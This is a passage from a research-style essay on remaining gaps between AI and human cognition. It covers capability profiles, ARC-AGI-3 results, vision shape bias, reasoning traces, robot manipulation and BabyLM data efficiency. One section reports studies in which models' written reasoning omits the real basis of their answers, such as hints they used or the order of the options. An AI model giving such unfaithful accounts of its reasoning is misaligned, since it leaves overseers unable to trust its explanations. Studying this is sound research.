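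Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that scores ten faculties separately instead of giving a total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

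To build a profile, testers give the system many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be secret so that developers cannot train on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. The people in the comparison sample get the same instructions and tools, and the testers estimate how uncertain each score is. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of imaginary systems. Many of the tests did not exist yet, and in March 2026 Google DeepMind launched a contest to create tests for half of the abilities on the list: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

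### What newer models can do

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The evidence about newer models therefore comes from tests of particular abilities, which do not provide a new total score.

GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must figure out for themselves, tests something similar. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, scored 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. R&D World reports that it did so with an OpenAI program that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls, and that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Some other developers' models are still behind,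 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

*CogJev* (2026) reports results on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example of adaptation. People scored 50%, while seven openly available models scored 25% to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Claude models that could reason before answering scored about 65%, but on only 74 decisions from two people's sessions.

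*AwarenessBench* (2026) suggests that leading models match people on many functions but lag in metacognition and self-awareness. The models' abilities were also much more uneven, with scores on different functions typically spanning 45 points, compared with 9 for groups of people. None of these tests measures whether a model can remember what it learned a month earlier, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

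### Where the lists disagree

The lists don't even contain the same kinds of things. Chatham lists mostly machinery, Lake and colleagues list principles of learning, and the two measuring frameworks list abilities. Chalmers chose his six features for their bearing on consciousness.

How much a machine's weakness in intuitive physics matters depends on the list. Lake and colleagues treat intuitive physics as a foundation for learning. Burnell and colleagues count it as a kind of knowledge and put it under memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test it by asking whether events in videos are physically possible. This is one of five kinds of task that share four points, so a machine that was hopeless at intuitive physics would lose perhaps one point on their list.

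The two frameworks also disagree about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body as part of generation, but Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills. Metacognition and social cognition each have their own heading in only one of the frameworks.

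Even the number of items depends on the method. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) started with 18 capabilities and had two language models rate how much each task demanded of each one. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings did not agree well enough, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because many of them tended to occur together. One of the dropped capabilities covered attention, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate faculty. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues to two.

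Listing the differences may still be possible despite these disagreements, since two maps of a city can divide it into different districts and both be accurate. But anyone who claims that only three differences remain, for example, needs to say which list they are counting from.

### Gaps that nobody has noticed

A more basic worry is that people can list only the gaps they can see, and which gaps they see depends on the machines they have. Chatham did not mention inventing facts, which became an obvious problem only once machines could write fluently. Lake and colleagues did not include lasting memory among the ingredients they proposed in 2016, but nine years later Hendrycks and colleagues called it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, questions Hassabis's short timeline because its author had the impression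 that Hassabis was not sure he knew everything that was still missing.

Lists from psychology partly avoid this problem, because psychologists studied human abilities long before language models existed. However, factor analysis works from differences between people. If everyone had an ability to the same degree, scores on it would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything and the method would miss it. Machines might lack exactly the abilities that people share so completely that nobody thinks to test them.

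Studies of brain damage can help here. H.M., for example, could no longer form lasting memories of new events but kept his intelligence. Burnell and colleagues drew on patient studies, brain imaging and experiments as well as test scores, so their list is less exposed to the problem. But brain damage reveals an ability only when it removes that ability and leaves enough others intact for the loss to be noticeable.

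### Abilities and their causes

A list of abilities also doesn't identify causes. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as "constructs", categories that psychologists use to organise what they measure. An engineer can learn from a low reasoning score that a machine reasons badly on certain tasks, but not what to change.

Sometimes a weakness listed under one ability is caused by a weakness in another. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss a test in which people work out the pattern in a set of pictures. The best models of the time did worse than most people when given the pictures, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given a written description of the same puzzles. The models apparently had trouble seeing the puzzles, though this would have lowered their scores for reasoning.

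A single label can also cover several causes. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", learning from few examples, is a crude name for several intertwined capabilities, and asks whether learning to drive and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem are the same skill. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. *CogBattery* (2026) checks this by comparing how scores on 13 tasks correlate in people and in models, but its human data are incomplete because no group of people had done all 13.

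Researchers could instead list unsolved problems, as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* does. One of its entries is learning from video, which is harder than learning from text because a pixel, unlike a word, has no meaning of its own. A list of problems comes closer to giving an engineer something to work on, but it also relies more on the writer's theory of what is holding machines back.

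The seriousness of the objection depends on what the list is for. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, which is enough to decide whether a machine performs as well as people. Engineers who want to remove a difference usually need to know more. The objection is also stronger when the goal is human-like cognition, which depends on how the system does things.

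### Adding new items

If critics can add another item every time machines master one, no machine will ever complete the list. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly complain that AGI is "a constantly moving goalpost". One remedy is to fix the list in advance, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits their definition with this advantage. Its ten areas come from earlier psychological theory, so nobody can quietly narrow them to suit a particular machine. But the tests and weights were chosen later, with AI in mind, and the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted.

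The consultancy Forrester did keep to the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier, and announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met it. Forrester's first stage of AGI allows for a system that is unreliable and does not adapt to a user's preferences over months. A fixed definition therefore prevents the standard from being changed later, but it can't ensure that the standard was right.

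Adding an item to the list is not always evasion either. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points out that ARC-AGI-2 was meant as a low bar to move research forward, not as a test of whether a system is an AGI. Someone who said so before models passed it can ask for more afterwards without changing position. A new gap may also become visible only after an old one closes, just as a child must learn to read before anyone can see that she struggles with long novels. A reasonable test is whether the new item causes failures on tasks that both sides had already agreed a human-level machine should be able to do. If it doesn't, it may still be a difference from people, but it is not a reason to deny human-level performance.

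### Does a short list mean a short distance?

Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI definition, and Hiscott think that few differences remain and that most of them are manageable. They distinguish ordinary engineering from "standard breakthroughs", like the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and from "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think lasting memory needs a standard breakthrough and every other gap in GPT-5's scores needs only ordinary engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and has since become more confident. However, a model could reach 95 with only half marks for storing memories.

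In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, was answering a different claim. Some people argued that AI would cross the whole range of human intelligence very quickly, because the brains of the slowest and the cleverest humans are almost identical. Grace replied that the cleverest people may simply be better examples of the same design, rather than having a better design.

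She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because the car already contains almost all the design work that a fast one needs. Someone building a car from scratch doesn't have that design work, and getting from their first car to a rocket car could take two centuries. They might still wrongly conclude that once their car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best car in the yard.

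A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one. Grace notes that AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and that this didn't mean it was about to pass a living one. When a reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important thing, she agreed that the difference was important, but her point was that superficial structural similarity is not enough.

Grace was writing about how fast AI would cross the human range, but her examples also show why counting differences is a poor way to measure distance. A broken rocket car and a new design with no way of delivering fuel could each have only one difference from a working rocket car, but a mechanic can repair the broken car, while someone has to invent the new design's missing part. Similarly, neither H.M. nor GPT-5 could store new memories of events. The rest of H.M.'s brain had evolved to work with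 the part he lost, and surgeons still could not restore it. Nobody designed GPT-5's network to work with such a memory, so adding one might require changes elsewhere.

A long list of differences can also make the distance between computers and humans look greater than it is. Half of Chatham's differences turned out not to need removing for a wide range of work. A score near zero can mislead in the same way, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within months.

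Khoja and Hiscott count the items and estimate how hard each will be. Their evidence is better for some items than for others. On one set of visual reasoning tasks, scores rose from 44% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71% for GPT-5 in 2025, compared with a human average of 89%, so it was reasonable to expect ordinary engineering to close much of the gap. For lasting memory, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, so they had no trend to extend. They relied instead on the attention leading companies were giving the problem and on remarks such as one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that many ideas close to existing ones might work.

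## Differences that have narrowed: seeing, reasoning in steps, and acting in the world

The argument's second premise is that engineers can remove each relevant difference between machines and people. Their work on three differences gives some idea of how such work proceeds. Image-recognition networks relied on different features of a picture than people do, language models answered without first working through the problem, and programs that could see or talk could not pick up objects.

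### Shape and texture

A cat with the skin of an elephant still looks like a cat to people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures like this and showed them to people and neural networks. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, clock or chair. They were told that there was no right answer.

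When people's responses matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For four well-known networks, the figure was between 17% and 43%. All four were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that can probably be classified with little use of overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's overall shape, included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

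Geirhos and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. ResNet-50, one of the four networks, had chosen shape over texture 22% of the time. After training on the repainted pictures, the same design chose shape 81% of the time, and it coped better with nearly every kind of distortion they tried. This looks like removing a difference between computers and humans, since the network itself had changed.

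But it is less clear what they had removed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in these pictures covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence of texture than of shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed out the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. It kept 83% after a coarser shuffle, which mainly disrupts the overall outline. These results suggest that the early networks relied mostly on small local shapes. A modern training procedure raised the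 28% figure to 62% without changing the network's design. Engineers therefore narrowed a real difference between people and networks, but the usual description of that difference was probably wrong.

The score can also mislead, because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20% (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). A network can therefore appear to become more human-like just by getting worse at textures.

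### Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

Shared errors are a better sign of a shared process than equal accuracy, and vision researchers measure them with a statistic called error consistency. Suppose two people each recognise 80% of a set of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and their error consistency is 0.5.

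*Beyond accuracy* (2020) reported that, by this measure, the networks of the time shared errors with people little more often than chance would predict, although they agreed closely with one another. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most sets, but they still made different mistakes. Training on far more pictures often made their mistakes more like people's, though not on every set.

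*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for some larger models on the same pictures. In the row for people, error consistency is the average agreement between pairs of people.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion weights | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
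| OpenCLIP, trained on pictures and captions | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, given blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Wolff and colleagues attribute Imagen's humanlike results to the way it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Some researchers had suspected that the results came from learning to generate pictures. When Wolff and colleagues blurred pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, the share of its choices based on shape rose from 60% to 96%, and more than half of the gap in error consistency disappeared, with no further training.

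The researchers think the blur works because the people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. In that time, the eye and the early stages of the visual system pass on mostly coarse detail. Blurring the pictures limits the machine in the same way, and its accuracy drops by six percentage points, to exactly the human average.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a machine that makes no mistakes cannot make the same mistakes as people. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this test is 0.674, which a machine can reach only if its accuracy is about 67%. They also suspect that a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people do not use. If so, once a machine recognises objects as accurately as people do, engineers must choose between making it more accurate and keeping its behaviour human-like.

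Networks may be able to make more shape choices, up to a point, without losing accuracy. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a network on degraded pictures that improved on a schedule meant to match human development from birth to age 25. Ordinary training gave 34% shape choices and 63% accuracy. One version of the schedule gave 70% shape choices and slightly better accuracy, 65%. Another reached 90% shape choices, which is within the human range, but they had tuned that version to prioritise shape over recognition.

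All of these networks saw sharp pictures in the final tests, so the change was in the networks themselves. The order of the degraded pictures also mattered, because showing them in random order produced a weaker effect. Lu and colleagues found, contrary to most earlier work, that the gradual improvement in contrast had a much larger effect than the gradual loss of blur. Of the vision results, this one comes closest to removing a difference between computers and humans, since the network gained a human property through something like human visual development. It remained well short of human vision in other ways. When the researchers hid simple shapes in complicated scenes, which people find easy to spot, the network identified 36% of them, compared with 15% for ChatGPT-4o.

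More recent comparisons also find that models and people are partly alike. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the altered pictures by how hard people found them. On moderately hard pictures, people's errors matched other people's more than they matched any model's. However, when a person and a model were both wrong, several models gave the person's wrong answer almost as often as another person would. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested whether 86 networks could recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. Neither a network's accuracy nor its shape-texture score fully predicted how well it did on this test.

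*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports that models combining vision with language favour shape over texture more than their own image-processing components do, and that a prompt can shift the balance. A shape score for such a model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined how models spanning a decade described scenes, and found that the only type of error that remained significant in the newest models was relying on different parts of the picture than people do.

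### Looking again

Nearly all of these experiments gave people only a glimpse, so when a network outperforms people on them, the people had no time to look properly. Outside the laboratory, people move their eyes, form a guess and check it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) tests this kind of looking. Its tasks include following a rope through a tangle and listing the labels it passes, counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and finding every piece of fabric with the same outline as a template. The shapes and positions are too irregular for a short description to capture, so describing the picture once and then reasoning about the description doesn't help. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items and took about half a minute on each. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

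Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, and made each item almost a hundred times as expensive. On tasks that required following a path, models usually went wrong in the first step or two. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew.

Zhang and colleagues then let the models compensate for their weak vision by writing and running their own image-analysis code. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 50.6%, with each item costing $7.63 and taking 14 minutes. The code measured and matched outlines well but was unreliable on realistic textures. In one maze, it mistook a shadowed hedge for a path. The model had a picture of the faulty result but did not notice the error, because that would have required the visual skill the code was replacing.

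These scores are from July 2026 and may not last, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly that year. But the test shows that networks could catch up with people at recognising objects while remaining far behind at another part of seeing, which the older tests left out.

### Working through the steps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If it has to answer a long problem straight away, it must fit all the working into very few tokens, somewhat like a person asked to multiply two large numbers on the spot. Researchers found that models did better when a prompt led them to write intermediate steps first. Each step becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next one, as a person does when working on paper.

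At first, users had to ask a language model to reason in steps. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) contrasts GPT-4, which could write out its reasoning when prompted, with OpenAI's o1, which produces a long chain of thought before every reply. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this change in training as a move from only reducing prediction errors to also maximising reward. A model can earn that reward with reasoning that no human has written.

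Pretraining seems to supply much of what a model needs to reason in steps. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a single cue word can move a pretrained model towards step-by-step reasoning. When Olmo-3-7B began a paragraph of a mathematical answer with "Okay", its internal activity became more like the activity associated with written-out reasoning, and the effect was still present 255 tokens later. In ordinary web text, the same word had only a brief effect.

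Models perform much better than they did at the time of GPT-4. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics. This improvement doesn't establish whether models now reason as people do. One way to investigate that is to look for traces of their original training.

### Embers of autoregression

Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words so far. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to do this would be better at giving common answers than rare ones, even on tasks where an answer's frequency should not matter. They compared this to back pain in humans, whose spines evolved for walking on four legs.

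In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the sentences correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its mistakes tended to turn strange sentences into ordinary ones. In "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" it changed "owl" to "own", and in advice to collaborate with "otters" it changed "otters" to "others". A tired proofreader might make the same mistakes, but a person decoding letter by letter would get "owl".

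GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With a cipher that moved letters ten places instead of the more common 13, some of its answers were unrelated to the coded message, including one that gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

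Tom Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist who worked on the study, returned to the theme in an essay for the *Guardian* in May 2026. He gave two examples. When counting letters, GPT-4 did much better if the right answer was 30 than if it was 29. The second example is choosing which of two concentrations, 685 or 791, is closer to 785. The answer is 791, which is 6 away, while 685 is 100 away. But 685 differs from 785 by a single digit, so a system that learned about numbers as pieces of text can choose it by mistake. A person who knows what the numbers mean would have to be very careless to do the same.

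The GPT-4 results are out of date, because they describe a 2023 model that did not reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tasks on an early version of o1 to see whether training for reasoning had removed the effect. On the ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the most and least likely sentences was 45 percentage points, up from 38 for GPT-4.

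The effect of task rarity had weakened more. For instance, o1 was almost perfect at making acronyms from the first letters of words and at the rarer task of making them from the second letters. But it used far more tokens on the rarer task, and when McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

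McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 probably went through a great deal of next-word training before it was trained to reason, so it shows the effects of both. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI has not published the details. Their follow-up covers only one model, from September 2024, so it does not settle how 2026 models would do. Accuracy on the easier tasks was already close to 100%, so anyone repeating the experiment now would need to use harder tasks or count tokens to find out whether the effect had disappeared or was only hidden by high scores.

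### Are the written steps the real ones?

A chain of thought looks like a record of human reasoning, with false starts and corrections, but the model might reach its answer in some other way and write plausible steps alongside it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2026 review, argues that researchers have been too quick to treat the steps as an explanation. It cites an experiment in which changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice test lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and gave reasons for whichever option they had picked. In other experiments, models made errors in their written steps and still gave correct final answers, so at least part of the computation must have happened outside those steps.

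*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes similar findings. Models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. The steps tend to be more faithful when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing them down.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much the answers of 16 models depended on each step of their written reasoning. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, reached 54% on school-level mathematics problems. But a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee faithful steps. In reasoning mode, when Grok-4 judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, only 1.4% of its steps were necessary, a lower share than without that mode. Perhaps the task is so easy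 that it needs no step-by-step reasoning.

People, too, often give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, so unfaithful steps don't by themselves show that a model's process is unlike a human's. The effect of common and rare answers is better evidence of a difference, because it concerns the model's errors rather than its explanations.

Engineers have removed part of this difference. A model that writes out steps and uses them, without prompting from a user or help from an outside program, has an ability that people have and earlier models lacked. But engineers have not shown that the steps work as a person's do. They serve roughly the same purpose as a person's notes when the model's answer depends on them; otherwise, only the text resembles human reasoning.

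### Giving a model hands

Language models have no body, and until fairly recently most programs that controlled robots could not process language. Engineers have tried to address both problems with vision-language-action models, which take in pictures from a robot's cameras and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and output a series of movements for the arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. They hope that what the model learned about towels from the internet will help it handle a real one.

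These models can do well on tasks that resemble their training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that the model VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of short tasks with one real robot arm, compared with 77.5% for a similar model without the same pretraining on robot data. On tasks that needed two arms, the figures were 72% and 44%. The advantage was largest on long tasks under conditions unlike those in training, where VLAct scored 82.5% and the other model 47.5%, with partial credit for each completed step. Each task had only ten attempts, so a single attempt could change a task's score by ten points.

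Even good results often depend on practice at the specific task. In *LM-X* (2026), average success on three tasks with one real robot was 85%, compared with 33% for a rival model, but every model had first trained on demonstrations of those exact tasks. A person can usually put a bowl on a coaster in an unfamiliar kitchen without practising first.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It uses a cheap, standardised robot set-up so that different laboratories can repeat the same tests. On eight tasks under conditions that differed from the training data, the robot succeeded in 27% of attempts. It put bread on a plate in 73% of attempts, folded a towel in 47% and put a bowl on a coaster in 33%. It did worst on the four tasks that involved a number, such as pressing a button a given number of times, where it averaged 10%, compared with 43% on the other four. The robot may have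 less trouble handling objects than keeping track of what it has already done.

New tasks are harder still. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on tasks it had not been trained on, such as closing a laptop or putting an umbrella in a stand. The model succeeded in 24% of attempts. Its success rate on familiar tasks varied widely, with 100% for taking meat off a grill, 87% for closing a jar and 0% for placing cups on a holder.

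A model can also succeed without understanding the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports a success rate of 52.6% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, but a version that relied on vision alone still reached 44.7%. In a familiar scene with a can next to an open drawer, there may be only one obvious thing to do. *VP-VLA* (2026) reached 53.8% on the same tasks by marking the target object and its destination on the image.

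None of these results comes with a human score. An adult using her own hands would probably do nearly all of these tasks at the first attempt. A fairer test of the model would have a person control the same robot arm, with the same cameras, because some failures may be due to a clumsy gripper. People often record the training demonstrations this way, which suggests that the arms can physically do much of what the models fail to do. Robots are well below human level on unfamiliar household tasks, but how far below will remain unclear until somebody publishes such a comparison.

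A robot arm gives a model an ability it lacked, and no tool could replace it for folding a towel. But this is a small part of what having a body means for a person. The model learns mostly by copying recorded movements. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired or hurt, and it had no early childhood spent finding out what its hands could do. If those experiences affect how people think, engineers have hardly begun to remove this difference.

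### Why some gaps close faster

In all three cases, engineers made substantial progress by changing what the system learned from, often without changing its basic design. ResNet-50 classified objects by shape after training on repainted photographs, and language models reasoned at length after being rewarded for correct answers. This is encouraging for premise 2, because changing the training is usually easier than inventing a new kind of machine. But none of the three differences has disappeared, so the evidence so far supports only the claim that engineers can narrow such differences, sometimes by a great deal.

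How quickly these differences narrow seems to depend on how easily an attempt can be checked. A computer can mark a mathematical answer almost at once, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems. A robot has to fold a real towel, and then somebody has to judge the result and crumple the towel again. People have also written down an enormous amount of reasoning but made comparatively few recordings of robots at work. Simulated kitchens make practice easier, although the success rate there was still only a little over half.

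The cases also differ in how useful the human property is. Writing out steps made language models much more capable, so every developer had a reason to adopt it. Training a vision network to favour shape, as people do, can make it more robust, but accuracy fell in both Wolff's and Lu's experiments when networks were brought closest to human choices and errors. A developer who wants the most accurate system would stop before that point, leaving some of the difference in place.

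Finally, the gaps are connected. In the summer of 2026, the best models could not reliably follow a rope through a photograph of a tangle, and a robot untangling the rope has to follow it again after every pull.

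## Learning from little data and learning on the job

Developers narrowed the gaps in vision, reasoning and robotics mainly by giving networks more or better training data. People need far less data, and they keep learning all their lives, whereas a language model usually stops learning when its training ends. These two differences, in data efficiency and continual learning, come up more often than any others in discussions of what machines still lack.

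### A childhood in words

A child who hears 27,000 words a day hears about 100 million by age ten, and many children hear fewer. Current language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is about 10,000 times the child's total.

These ratios overstate the difference, because a model also learns contract law, organic chemistry and a good deal of Icelandic from its trillions of words, and no ten-year-old knows all of that. A fairer test would give a model only as many words as a child encounters and check whether it learns what children learn.

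In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller division. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million words of children's stories and 20 million words of subtitles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants may use other texts if they keep to the word limit.

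Since 2025 the rules have also limited models to about ten passes through the standard collection. In the 2024 round, models that repeated the text more had scored higher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. They set no limit on computing power, partly because a child's brain probably does more computing than any of the entries.

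One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in a point of grammar, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and understanding of text. A separate group of tests measures how human-like a model is. In one, the invented verb "veed" could have the past tense "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and a model scores well if its preferences match people's.

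The table shows the best scores from the 2025 round. The baselines are models that the organisers trained for comparison, in some cases using the previous year's winning method.

| What the model learned from | Language tasks: best new model | Language tasks: best baseline | Human-likeness: best new model | Human-likeness: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
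| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Words and images | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |
| Words and a teacher model | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

With 100 million words of training text, nobody beat the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. With 10 million, one team did slightly better than the baselines by training its model on the missing words that were hardest for it to predict.

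The most popular idea was curriculum learning, which means putting the material in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard, as parents and schools do. But Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network's design or its training objective worked better. Ordering may still help with some skills. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a curriculum slightly lowered one model's accuracy on BLiMP but raised its score on a supplement to the test by 8.5 points. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a participant in the 2024 round also thought that some inspiration from how children learn language had helped, and that recombining the data could partly make up for having less.

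In 2026, Choshen and colleagues stopped running separate divisions for models trained on images and models with a teacher model, because no image entry had beaten the baselines and no teacher entry had beaten the best models trained on text alone. The image results are weak evidence about how children learn, because only one model entered that division in 2025 and it had to use ready-made encodings of the pictures.

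Models can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on the grammar test BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best BLiMP score in the 2026 contest was 80.75% by early May, and that a French model trained within the same limit of 100 million words scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. Everyday knowledge is much harder to learn from so little text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a top score of 59.54% for the 100-million-word division on a test of such knowledge, where guessing gets about 50%. A prize-winning 2025 paper found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as by saying something irrelevant.

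The models don't learn in the same order as children either. Researchers can work out when a model learns each word and compare this with the age at which children learn it. In the 2026 contest, the words that a standard baseline learned early tended to be ones that children learn late. A new model that beat the baseline on most tests showed no reliable relationship between its order and children's. So even a model that reaches a child's level of grammar from as many words as a child hears may have learned it differently.

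### Is a word count a fair comparison?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that every animal inherits a nervous system that guides what it learns and how fast. Newborn babies turn towards faces and speech. Infants also pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, so they set their own curriculum. A language model starts with random weights, so pretraining has to stand in for evolution, as Karpathy suggested. Short lives also gave quick learners an advantage in evolution.

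This defence of the models is only partly right. Genes can't contain English, since a baby learns whatever language it hears. Evolution must instead have supplied an inductive bias, which steers the child towards the right conclusions sooner, and a model that lacks it really is a less efficient learner. The defence does explain where the difference came from, and it suggests that engineers might reduce it by finding a better starting point for the models.

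Children also see, touch and act. A common rough estimate is that each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second. At that rate, one eye would send about 160 trillion bytes in ten years of twelve-hour days. Ten trillion words of text, at about six bytes each, come to only 60 trillion bytes, so on this count the child has had more data than the model. But most of what an eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before, and children born blind still learn to talk. Acting may matter more than the quantity of sensation. A child who pushes a cup off the table to see what happens is running an experiment. Dupoux and colleagues note that a system that only observes has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

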